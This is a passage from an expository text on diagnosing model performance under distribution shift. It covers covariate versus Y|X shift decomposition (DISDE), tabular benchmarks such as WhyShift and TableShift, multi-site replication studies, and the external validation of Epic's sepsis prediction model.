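Weighting by inputs can correct only the part of a performance loss that comes from a change in the inputs. In real data, the relation between inputs and outcomes may also change from one place or year to another. With outcomes from both environments, an analyst can estimate how much each change contributes to the loss. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) propose a method for this, called distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*.

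### How DISDE divides a loss

We can compare P(Y|X) between two environments only on inputs that occur in both. DISDE therefore makes the comparison on a shared input distribution $S$, which has a high density only where the training density $p$ and the test density $q$ are both high:

$$s(x)\ \propto\ \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Let $L_P(x)$ be the predictor's expected loss on cases with input $x$ in the training environment, and $L_Q(x)$ the same in the test environment. The change in average loss is then a sum of three terms:

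$$\underbrace{E_S[L_P]-E_P[L_P]}_{\text{from training to shared inputs}}+\underbrace{E_S[L_Q-L_P]}_{\text{changed } P(Y|X)}+\underbrace{E_Q[L_Q]-E_S[L_Q]}_{\text{from shared to test inputs}}$$

The first term is large if the test environment has more of the cases that the model already predicted poorly in training. The last is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. Both count as loss due to inputs, but Cai and colleagues warn that the split between them can be somewhat arbitrary.

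Nobody has a sample from $S$, but a classifier can supply one:

1. Pool equal numbers of cases from the two environments, and train a classifier to estimate the probability $\pi(x)$ that a case with input $x$ came from the test environment.
2. Weight each training case by $\pi(x)$ and each test case by $1-\pi(x)$. Both weighted samples then have the input distribution $S$.
3. Compute the predictor's average loss on the training sample, the weighted training sample, the weighted test sample and the test sample, in that order.
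4. Subtract each average from the next.

The training cases in step 3 must be held out from fitting, or overfitting would look like a shift. The method also needs a loss that is an average over cases, so it doesn't apply directly to the F1 scores from the Boston hospitals.

In the example of the two hypothetical hospitals, Hospital A has 80% routine patients and Hospital B has 80% complex ones, so the shared distribution is half and half. The results for two predictors are:

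| Squared error | Single rate of 18% | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.1476 | 0.1220 |
| Shared distribution | 0.2244 | 0.1700 |
| Hospital B | 0.3012 | 0.2180 |
| Increase due to inputs | 0.1536 | 0.0960 |
| Increase due to changed P(Y\|X) | 0 | 0 |

DISDE correctly finds no Y|X shift, but it attributes the whole increase to the inputs for both predictors, even though the perfect one can't be improved. A loss due to inputs can come from harder cases, too few training examples of the kind that became common, or a misspecified model, and DISDE's three terms don't separate these causes.

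### An omitted input

Cai and colleagues trained a random forest on 2018 census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, and tested it in Maryland. Its accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. They also built two samples that favoured people aged 25 or under and tested models trained on them on the general population. The table gives the loss in percentage points of accuracy:

| Training data and test data | Training to shared inputs | Changed P(Y\|X) | Shared to test inputs |
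|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people up to 25, to everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Mostly people up to 25, to everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

About three-quarters of the loss in Maryland came from a change in P(Y|X). The standard error is about 1 point for that term and about 0.7 points for each input term, so the inputs may have contributed close to nothing.

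However, Cai and colleagues had created this Y|X shift by leaving education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment. When the researchers added education and trained a new model on West Virginia data, it reached 70% in Maryland.

The general mechanism is simple. If $u$ is an omitted input and $e$ an environment, then

$$P_e(Y|x)=\sum_u P(Y|x,u)\,P_e(u|x).$$

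Even if $P(Y|x,u)$ is the same everywhere, $P(Y|X)$ can change when the distribution of $u$ among people with the same recorded inputs differs between datasets. A covariate shift in the full set of inputs then looks like a $Y|X$ shift in the recorded ones. Suppose the two hypothetical hospitals didn't record whether a patient was routine or complex, and their patients had the same distribution of recorded inputs. The shared distribution would equal both input distributions, so DISDE would attribute the single rate's whole increase of 0.1536 to a change in $P(Y|X)$, even though the predictor, the patients and the errors would be the same as before.

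The two age samples show what a loss due to inputs can mean. With nobody over 25 in the training data, overlap fails and weighting can't help, but training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When older people were merely scarce, weighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. That gain is larger than the entire loss, about 7.5 points, so harder cases can't have been the only problem. Because a random forest is flexible, the gain may reflect scarce data as much as a model class that was too small.

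Where overlap fails, the label "due to inputs" is also partly a convention. Any change in P(Y|X) among people unlike those in the training data falls into the last term. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) prove that an average change in P(Y|X) has no definite value when some inputs occur in only one environment. They propose a measure that pairs each training input with nearby test inputs and compares the outcomes within pairs. This measure is always defined, but it mixes the two kinds of shift. If the rule is $y=x^2$ everywhere and the inputs move from between 0.5 and 0.6 to between 0.9 and 1, the measure gives a Y|X shift of 0.6, although the rule hasn't changed. Chen and Xia conclude that a large Y|X shift explains why models that predict the heat stability of enzymes fail on new enzyme families, but part of the shift they measure could come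 from the distance between inputs.

### WhyShift

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used DISDE on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, WhyShift, has five tabular datasets. Three come from the American Community Survey and cover income, moving home and public health insurance. The other two cover the severity of traffic accidents and the length of taxi rides. They tested 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations and applied DISDE to XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

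The seven main settings, each with one source of training data and one or more test environments, give 169 source-target pairs. Among the pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy, Y|X shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. The main text gives 169 as the number of pairs with losses this large, but the appendix shows that 169 is the total number of pairs. The percentages would match 41 and 33 of 47 pairs. The pairs are far from independent, because 150 of the 169 come from only three source states.

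Liu and colleagues describe one pair from each setting in detail. The fourth column below is their total loss multiplied by the share not due to Y|X shift. The last column is the R squared of a straight line that predicts a configuration's test accuracy from its source accuracy, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data and test data | Loss (points) | Share due to Y\|X shift | Points due to inputs | R squared |
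|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0 | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 8.6 | 0.04 |
| Insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 5.6 | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 11.2 | 0.84 |

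Input shift can matter even when Y|X shift accounts for most of the loss. In the accident model, input shift caused a loss of 8.6 points, more than the total loss of the model that moved from 2010 to 2017.

The balance also depends on the dataset. Across all 22 settings, Liu and colleagues looked at pairs that lost more than 5 points. For income, Y|X shift accounted for most of the loss in 67 of 69 such pairs. Input shift accounted for most of the loss in all four pairs that differed only in year, and in most pairs from three of the four states used to train accident models. The accident data have 47 inputs and the income data only 9, which fits the idea that much apparent Y|X shift comes from omitted inputs. But accident models trained in Texas had the same 47 inputs and still lost accuracy mainly through Y|X shift.

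Liu and colleagues tested the idea on the move from California to Puerto Rico. They used models fitted to the shared distribution to find where P(Y|X) differed most, and a small decision tree pointed to college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Such jobs depend on communication, so they added English proficiency from the survey. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico but only from 81.4% to 81.5% in California, which cut the loss from about 10 points to about 2. An analyst with data from California alone would have had little reason to add English proficiency. Adding it made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota.

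This is good evidence that the input matters, but weaker evidence that adding it makes the same rule hold in both places. About 89% of the Puerto Ricans in the data earned less than $50,000, compared with 59% of the Californians. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would therefore be right more often in Puerto Rico than the improved model. If limited English goes with low pay in California, the new input could help just by lowering the predictions for most Puerto Ricans.

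The shift from younger to older people is the only pure covariate shift in the table, and Liu and colleagues constructed it. They split Californians at age 25, then drew 80% of the training data from the younger group and 80% of the test data from the older group. Age is one of the inputs, so selecting on it leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. The largest density ratio is about 4, as in the example of the two hospitals. DISDE correctly attributed none of the loss to Y|X shift.

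Liu and colleagues take the loss of 11.2 points as a sign that covariate shift still severely affects existing methods, but the loss may come mostly from a change in how hard incomes are to predict. Few people under 25 earn $50,000, so their incomes are easy to predict, and even the best possible predictor would probably lose accuracy under this shift.

Their regret results are consistent with this. They trained XGBoost on the largest demographic group in each of five widely used datasets and tested it on the smallest, for example training on white men and testing on non-white women. Its error was only slightly above the lowest that XGBoost could reach on the smallest group. So for a flexible model, these population changes added little error beyond any change in how difficult the predictions were, though a linear model might have done worse.

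### When accuracy at home predicts accuracy elsewhere

An analyst who can test models only on familiar data hopes that the best model on that data will also be the best on new data. Research on images had found a strong linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data, known as "accuracy on the line". In WhyShift, the relation was strong in the two pairs where inputs caused most of the loss, with R squared of 0.75 and 0.84, but R squared was at most 0.51 in the other five.

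A Y|X shift can break the relation because the best model on the original distribution predicts outcome rates that no longer hold. In the earlier hypothetical, a follow-up clinic at the new hospital has cut the readmission risk of complex patients from 50% to 30%. Among models that forecast a risk between 30% and 50% for these patients, the ones that do best at Hospital A do worst at the new hospital.

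If P(Y|X) is unchanged, models have the same target in training and test, and a model that comes closer to it on the training inputs will often come closer on the test inputs. But this isn't guaranteed. In the earlier example with $Y=S+S^2$, P(Y|X) never changed, but the linear model that used the unstable feature was more accurate than the model without it on the training distribution, and less accurate once the feature's correlation reversed.

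Among the five WhyShift pairs with mostly Y|X shift, a larger Y|X share didn't go with a weaker relation. The taxi pair had a share of 100% and an R squared of 0.51, while the accident pair had 60% and 0.04. R squared also depends on which models the researchers include. A line can fit hundreds of good and bad configurations well without helping to choose among the best few.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, trained 19 kinds of model on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks and found a closer relation, with a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy in the training environment and accuracy in the new one. This is compatible with the WhyShift results, which compare models on a single task. The TableShift figure pools all the tasks, so part of the correlation arises because some tasks are easier than others in both environments.

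In both benchmarks, models that fit the training distribution better were usually no more robust to shift. In WhyShift, tree-based models had competitive test accuracy in six of the seven pairs, but they lost about as much accuracy under shift as other methods. In TableShift, no method consistently beat standard tree-based models, and the methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between in-distribution and shifted accuracy mainly by performing worse in-distribution.

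### TableShift and the change in outcome rates

In TableShift, a well-tuned tree-based model lost between 1.25 points, when predicting income in another region, and 34.5 points, when predicting whether pupils at other schools would answer their next question correctly. A model predicting whether diabetic patients would be readmitted within 30 days lost 5.9 points on patients admitted from a different source. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant loss, so the benchmark can't show how often shifts do harm.

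They found that the size of the loss correlated at about 0.7 with the change in the overall outcome rate, but had no clear relation to their measures of covariate shift or Y|X shift. However, a change in the outcome rate doesn't show which shift occurred. In the hospital examples, a different mix of patients changes the readmission rate through covariate shift alone, and the follow-up clinic changes it through Y|X shift alone.

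In an exploratory analysis from the same study, the change in a model's predictions between environments had a correlation of 0.99 with the change in the inputs. Gardner and colleagues suggest that covariate shift may drive the losses that home accuracy and outcome rates do not explain. But a fixed model's predictions can change only if its inputs do, so a strong correlation is to be expected whatever causes the loss.

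### Hidden confounders

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that omitted inputs cause most such shifts. They focus on hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome. A state's economic policy, for instance, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If a hidden confounder has a different distribution in another state, then P(X), P(Y|X) and the outcome rate can all change together. Pure covariate shift would then be rare in recorded data, even if the outcome depended on the recorded and hidden variables in the same way everywhere.

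Their evidence that this happens is uneven. They estimated all these shifts on eight TableShift datasets and found every one significantly above zero. But they measure Y|X shift as the information that the environment adds about the outcome once the inputs are known. For a yes-or-no outcome, this can't exceed 1 bit, and seven of the eight estimates are about 2, so the estimates can't show how large the Y|X shifts are.

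The comparison of different sets of inputs is more convincing. Averaged over the datasets, XGBoost's accuracy in new environments was 69.9% with only the inputs that clearly cause the outcome, 76.7% after adding those that arguably do, and 77.0% with all inputs. The accuracy gap between familiar and new environments also shrank, from 11.3 points to about 8. Reddy and colleagues argue that the extra inputs help because they carry information about the hidden ones.

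This result may differ from the simulations, where irrelevant inputs made linear models unstable, because the simulations included all the relevant inputs. In real data, an extra input may stand in for a variable that nobody recorded. Dropping it then removes information, which may help or hurt depending on whether the input's link to the unrecorded variable is stable.

### Tabular foundation models

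Recent models for tabular data use in-context learning, like the transformers trained on regression problems. Developers train these tabular foundation models on a very large number of datasets, many of them synthetic. A user then gives the model a training table as the prompt, and it predicts the target values for new rows.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models on three TableShift datasets, though two models were too demanding to run on the largest dataset. The c-statistic fell least, by 0.003, for predicting voter turnout in the South from data on other regions. It fell most, by 0.060, for predicting high blood lead levels in children whose households were at a different poverty level from those in the training data. Models that did better on data from the training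 distribution generally also did better on the shifted data, but their losses were no smaller.

These models can represent very complicated relations, so a rigid model class probably didn't cause the losses. The study doesn't separate the other possible causes, which include harder cases, scarce data and Y|X shift. Natural splits often combine several of them. For example, *When to Trust a PFN* (November 2026), which is about detecting harmful shifts in such models, uses a heart disease dataset. According to its appendix, a new hospital in that dataset brings both different patients and different measurement conventions.

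Another approach is to train the model on data that changes over time. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained a foundation model on synthetic datasets whose causal relations drift, and gave it the date of each case as an input. On 18 datasets, eight of them synthetic, its accuracy in later periods was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest existing method. The date can partly stand in for hidden variables such as new policies or equipment. The training data mixed covariate shift with Y|X shift, so we can't tell from the gain which of them the model learned to handle.

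### Images and text

Y|X shift should be rarer for images and text. Liu and colleagues point out that people usually assign the label by looking at the input, so the pixels or words contain most of what determines it. A photograph of a dog shows a dog in any country, whereas a person's age and occupation leave much of their income unexplained. The argument doesn't hold when labelling is careless, and Liu and colleagues did not support it with a measurement for text.

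For images, Cai and colleagues provide one. They studied networks that classify land use from satellite photographs, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards, with a different mix of regions. They applied DISDE to the features that the network computes just before its final prediction, because pixels are hard to compare directly. The table gives the loss in points of accuracy for ordinary training and for a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a method that trains the features to look alike in both periods:

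| | Due to a shift in the features | Due to a changed outcome given the features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.44 | −0.04 |
| DANN | 1.74 | 5.29 |

With ordinary training, nearly all of the loss came from the inputs, as expected from the argument about images. But that loss could be due to harder images, too few examples from some regions, or a misspecified network.

DANN removed most of the shift in the features, but its total loss was almost as large. The photographs were the same, so the relation between images and land use had not changed. The network probably discarded details that distinguished the two periods but also helped identify land use. Photographs with the same features could then have different labels in the two periods, just as people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of a job in West Virginia and Maryland.

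## Studies repeated across sites and systems in use

When many teams repeat one experiment with the same materials, procedures and definitions are mostly the same across sites. Any remaining difference between sites should come mainly from the participants, so covariate shift has a fair chance to explain it. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025; preprint 2024) tested how much covariate shift explains in two psychology projects. The Pipeline project repeated experiments on moral judgement in 29 populations. Many Labs 1 used 36 sites to repeat well-known experiments, such as one on whether people choose differently when a choice mentions losses instead of gains. Together they provide 680 studies of 25 hypotheses, and the recorded inputs include age, gender, education, income and political ideology.

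Most of the studies don't use a predictive model. They estimate an average treatment effect, which is the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated participants. Using one site's average effect to predict another's can fail in the same way as using Hospital A's single readmission rate at Hospital B. If a treatment works better on older people and the second site has older participants, the first site's average is too low for the second, even if people of the same age respond identically at both.

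Let $\varphi$ be one participant's contribution to the estimate. If half the participants receive the treatment, $\varphi$ is $2Y$ for a treated participant and $-2Y$ for an untreated one, so its average is the treatment effect. Let $\varphi_P(x)$ and $\varphi_Q(x)$ be the averages of $\varphi$ among people with inputs $x$ at the source site and the target site. The difference between the two effects is then

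$$E_Q[\varphi]-E_P[\varphi]=\underbrace{E_Q[\varphi_P(X)]-E_P[\varphi_P(X)]}_{\text{changed inputs}}+\underbrace{E_Q[\varphi_Q(X)-\varphi_P(X)]}_{\text{changed } P(Y|X)}.$$

Weighting by inputs corrects only the first term. Jin and colleagues call the second the conditional shift.

Jin and colleagues took every pair of sites, used one as the source and the other as the target, and built 95% prediction intervals for the target's estimated effect without using the target's outcomes. The intervals contained that estimate less than 95% of the time, both when they ignored the shift and when they corrected for the recorded inputs. This was true of corrections that used weights to match the two sites' averages and of those that combined weights with a model of the outcome. The corrected intervals sometimes did worse than the uncorrected ones because the correction understated the remaining uncertainty.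 In the examples they plot, correction didn't reliably bring the source estimates closer to the target's.

Coverage doesn't measure how much of the difference between sites the inputs explain. Jin and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of welfare-to-work experiments by Lu and colleagues, which put that share below 10%. They also cite a 2016 study by Kern and colleagues in which correcting for the inputs gave the right answer on average across many sites. Both findings can hold because errors can be large at each site and still cancel out on average.

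### Using the covariate shift to predict the rest

Inputs can change a lot and still explain little of the difference between sites. Suppose the treatment effect hardly depends on the recorded inputs, so that $\varphi_P(X)$ has a standard deviation of only 0.1, while individual values of $\varphi$ vary around it with a standard deviation of 2. If each part moves by 0.2 of its own standard deviation, the changed inputs alter the effect by 0.02 and the conditional shift alters it by 0.40. The conditional shift then accounts for 95% of the difference.

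Jin and colleagues therefore divide each shift by its spread:

$$t_{Y|X}=\frac{E_Q[\varphi-\varphi_P(X)]}{\mathrm{sd}_P(\varphi-\varphi_P(X))},\qquad t_X=\sqrt{\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{(E_Q[X_\ell]-E_P[X_\ell])^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(X_\ell)}}$$

$L$ is the number of inputs, which should be uncorrelated. The second measure uses the inputs themselves because the spread of $\varphi_P(X)$ is often close to zero, and dividing by it gives erratic results.

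On these scales, the conditional shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift, and the two tended to rise together. This is useful because an analyst can calculate $t_X$ before the target site has any outcomes. If $\hat\theta_w$ is the weighted estimate of the effect and $\hat s$ is the estimated standard deviation of $\varphi-\varphi_P(X)$, the prediction interval is

$$\hat\theta_w\pm t_X\,\hat s.$$

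With a weighted estimate of 0.50, a covariate shift of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 2, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.90.

Intervals of this kind reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals, which allow any conditional shift up to a set size, also did but were much wider. Jin and colleagues set that size from the outcomes at all the sites, which an analyst facing a new site wouldn't have. They also replaced the limits of ±1 on the ratio $t_{Y|X}/t_X$ with limits learned from other hypotheses at the same sites. Coverage was then close to 95%, and the intervals were nearly as short as those based on the true ratios.

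For other confidence levels, they suggest treating the ratio as normal with a standard deviation of, say, 0.75. A 95% interval would then need limits of about ±1.47, and limits of ±1 would cover only 82% of estimates. In practice, limits of ±1 covered 95% for most hypotheses, so the suggestion looks cautious for these two projects.

To explain the pattern, Jin and colleagues model the target population as a random distortion of the source population. They divide people into many small groups of equal size, defined by both the recorded inputs $X$ and unrecorded characteristics $U$, and let chance make each group more or less common. If $n_P$ and $n_Q$ are the numbers of participants and $\delta$ is the strength of the distortion, the expected squares of the two measures are roughly

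$$E[t_X^2]\approx\frac1{n_P}+\frac1{n_Q}+\delta^2,\qquad E[t_{Y|X}^2]\approx\frac1{n_P}+\frac1{n_Q}+r\,\delta^2.$$

The factor $r$ is the share of the variance of $\varphi-\varphi_P(X)$ that comes from people's characteristics. It is at most 1 because some of the variance comes from the random assignment to treatment, which works the same way at every site. With 200 participants per site, $\delta^2=0.03$ and $r=1/3$, the typical covariate shift is 0.20 and the typical conditional shift is 0.14. The conditional shift in this model comes entirely from unrecorded characteristics, as it did when Cai and colleagues left education out of their employment model.

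Small samples increase both measures, so the two may rise together partly because of sample size, not because recorded and unrecorded differences are linked. This matters little for the prediction intervals, which must allow for sampling error anyway, but it weakens the case that one kind of shift predicts the other.

The model also assumes that nobody deliberately chose the differences between groups. Jin and colleagues checked a third dataset, with 13 groups of participants that researchers had selected to be diverse. Correcting for the inputs was again insufficient. The intervals with limits of ±1 had valid coverage but were much wider than necessary, probably because the selection made the groups differ more in recorded characteristics than in unrecorded ones. It is more dangerous to recruit participants who match the source site's age, gender and education, because $t_X$ is then close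 to zero and the interval is very short, however much the two groups differ in other ways.

These projects isolate a change in inputs better than most field studies do, because researchers have outcomes from both sites and can estimate both terms. The results suggest that pure covariate shift is uncommon even when teams follow the same protocol. The projects don't measure how much accuracy a misspecified predictor loses when inputs change. That loss could be much larger than the change in an average effect that barely depends on the inputs.

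### Epic's sepsis model

Predictors in everyday use are rarely studied with such careful controls. A prominent example is a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It was a penalised logistic regression that Epic developed and validated on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

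Epic reported a c-statistic between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found a c-statistic of 0.63 in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

The two evaluations differed in both their patients and their definition of the outcome. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Singh says that Epic's analysis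 wasn't wrong, and that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently.

The c-statistic fell by 0.13 to 0.20, and the two sets of figures can't show how much of that was due to patient mix. Other results suggest that either patient mix or the change in the definition of sepsis could have a large effect. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applied one definition at four health systems, and the original model's c-statistic still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Differences between hospitals can therefore produce a gap as large as the original drop even when the definition stays the same. But those differences include how hospitals test and treat patients as well as which patients they have.

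Timing can have an equally large effect. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or tests. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) evaluated another, locally trained model in a single health system and found that its performance also varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. On this evidence, patient mix could explain anywhere from almost none to most of the gap between Epic's and Michigan's results.

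The most direct evidence on patient mix comes from a 2023 comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. If so, much of the drop in performance comes from harder cases, and a better model might not recover it. Nieboer and colleagues showed in simulations that the c-statistic can also fall simply because patients are more alike. A comparison of nine hospitals that differ in many ways can't separate these effects from the errors of an overly simple model.

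### A version fitted to each hospital

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees and allows each hospital to adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
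| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's own figures for this version were 0.83 to 0.86, which this time roughly matched the hospitals' results. The best and worst sites differed by 0.10, compared with 0.19 for the original version on the same encounters.

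The study can't isolate the effect of local adjustment, because Epic also changed the model class and addressed earlier criticisms of the method, and there are no results for the new model without local adjustment. Fitting a model to a hospital's own patients should still remove most of the regret that comes from fitting it elsewhere. Each health system had its own version of the model, so the remaining spread isn't instability. It probably reflects harder cases more than fitting to the wrong patients. Wong and colleagues note that the model did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and that earlier research had found sepsis that develops in hospital harder to predict.

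The mix of patients in the evaluation depended partly on hospital routine. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore have different test populations if one laboratory was faster.

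### Outcomes recorded during care

In everyday use, outcomes arrive late. Doctors can be certain about sepsis only after the fact, as Singh points out, and a 30-day readmission takes a month to rule out. A hospital can't check for a Y|X shift until it has the outcomes, and by then the readmission data describe patients and treatments from a month or more ago.

*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) studied one hospital where the same expert unit confirmed every case of sepsis, which kept the labelling consistent. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care, though significance depends on the number of cases as well as the strength of the association. Scores with fixed rules discriminated less well where their variables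 were less informative, while machine-learning models were more stable. We would expect this if the fixed rules were too simple. But the same measurement may also imply a different risk in intensive care, where patients are already under treatment, so keeping the labelling constant didn't isolate a change of inputs.

A model in use can also change the outcomes that analysts later use to evaluate it. If a hospital gives extra care to patients whom a model correctly rates as high-risk, fewer of them return and the forecasts look too high. An analyst who sees only inputs and outcomes would find a Y|X shift, as with the hypothetical follow-up clinic, but here the use of the model would have caused it.

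With sepsis, the distortion can make a model look better. Wong and colleagues used a definition that requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, and it counts an infection as suspected only if clinicians order a culture and antibiotics. Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert, and 20 would have met the definition without it. If the alert prompts doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for ten more of these patients who have organ dysfunction, the share of alerts counted as correct rises from 20% to 30%, even if none of the ten has an infection.

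Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They found that the overall rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level after the new version arrived, and point out that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. Both facts make a large distortion less likely, but the overall rate can stay steady even if different patients receive the label. The distortion would also favour the new version in the comparison, because its scores triggered the alerts while the old version ran silently. Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

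## Evaluations that reveal the instability

The usual way to test a model is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest and measure the average error on the part set aside. A random part has the same mix of inputs as the training data, so this test can't show how well the model predicts when the mix changes. Cross-validation, which repeats the procedure until every case has been tested once, has the same limitation.

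The line $y=x-1/6$, fitted to $x^2$ on inputs between 0 and 1, has an average squared error of about 0.0056 on 10,000 held-out inputs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.0054 to 0.0057. But across the ten input windows of width 0.1, the average squared error ranges from 0.0006 to 0.0151, and none of the ten values falls inside that interval. Their standard deviation is about 0.0054, almost as large as the overall average. More held-out data would narrow the interval but would not show how much the error varies between windows.

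### Three measures across environments

For a fixed predictor $f$ tested in $K$ environments, the average error, the stability error and the worst-environment error are

$$\bar R=\frac1K\sum_{e}R_e(f),\qquad S=\sqrt{\frac1{K-1}\sum_{e}\big(R_e(f)-\bar R\big)^2},\qquad R_{\max}=\max_e R_e(f).$$

Kuang and colleagues use the first two, with root mean squared error in place of $R_e$. For the line and its ten windows, the three values are 0.0056, 0.0054 and 0.0151.

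The average depends on which environments the analyst happens to have. Without the two end windows, the line's average error would be 0.0032.

A bad model can have a low stability error. A predictor that overshoots $x^2$ by 0.15 everywhere has a stability error of zero, but its squared error is 0.0225 in every window, which is higher than the line's error in its worst window. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, found a milder version of this trade-off in 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals. They trained random forests on one season and tested them on the other three. The errors of a model that used only humidity and wind speed varied over a range of 35, compared with 105 for a model that used all the weather inputs. But the two-input model had a higher average error in the new seasons, at 58 compared with 51. They had also picked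 the two stable inputs using data from all four seasons, which someone with data from a single season couldn't do.

The worst-environment error is sensitive to chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 100 groups of 50 people in which a model's true performance was 80% in every group. If that figure is accuracy, the lowest of the 100 measured values would average about 65% and the highest about 93%. With five such groups, the lowest would average about 73%. Adding small environments therefore makes a model look worse even when its true accuracy is the same everywhere.

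Sampling noise inflates the stability error too. If $\sigma_e$ is the standard error of the measured error in environment $e$, then

$$E[S^2]=\text{true variance}+\frac1K\sum_e\sigma_e^2.$$

In the simulation with 100 identical groups, $S$ is typically 5.7 percentage points although the true value is zero. To correct this, an evaluator can subtract an estimate of the last term from $S^2$ and report zero if the result is negative. The same correction works for squared error. With a noise variance of 0.01 in the outcomes around $x^2$ and only ten test cases per window, the line's uncorrected stability error would typically be about 0.0085 instead of 0.0054.

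Confidence intervals need a second correction because the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much a result varies, adds another round of noise about as large as the first with each resample. In simulations by Lum and colleagues where the groups differed, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance 10% to 15% of the time without correction, 60% to 68% with one correction and 93% to 95% with both. They also tested an income classifier on census data. The uncorrected intervals suggested that the share of high earners it identified differed by race and by age, but the intervals with both corrections included zero.

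All three measures use raw error, so even a perfect predictor looks unstable if some environments are noisier than others, as Hospitals A and B were.

### Ways to make test environments

| Design | Does P(Y\|X) stay fixed? | Shifts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting by place or time | Not necessarily | Real changes, but only those in the records |
| Sampling on a chosen input | Yes, if the model uses that input | Changes in that input within its observed range |
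| Varying a correlation between features | Yes, if selection depends only on the model's inputs | Changes in the chosen link |
| Searching for the worst group | Yes, if the search uses only the model's inputs | Any reweighting up to a chosen size, including implausible ones |

**Splitting by place or time.** The standard procedure is to hold out one environment, such as a hospital or a year, train on the others and repeat, according to *Domain Generalization* (2021), a survey of methods that learn from several environments to predict in new ones. This test is realistic because these environments differ in many ways at once, but for the same reason it can't isolate the effect of a change in inputs. There are also usually few environments. With four hospitals, the stability error is uncertain by about 40%, even if sampling noise within each hospital is negligible.

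**Sampling on a chosen input.** The analyst draws test cases from existing data so that one input has a new distribution, as Liu and colleagues did with age. But if the model doesn't use age, sampling on it can change P(Y|X) for the inputs the model does use, as leaving out education did in the employment example.

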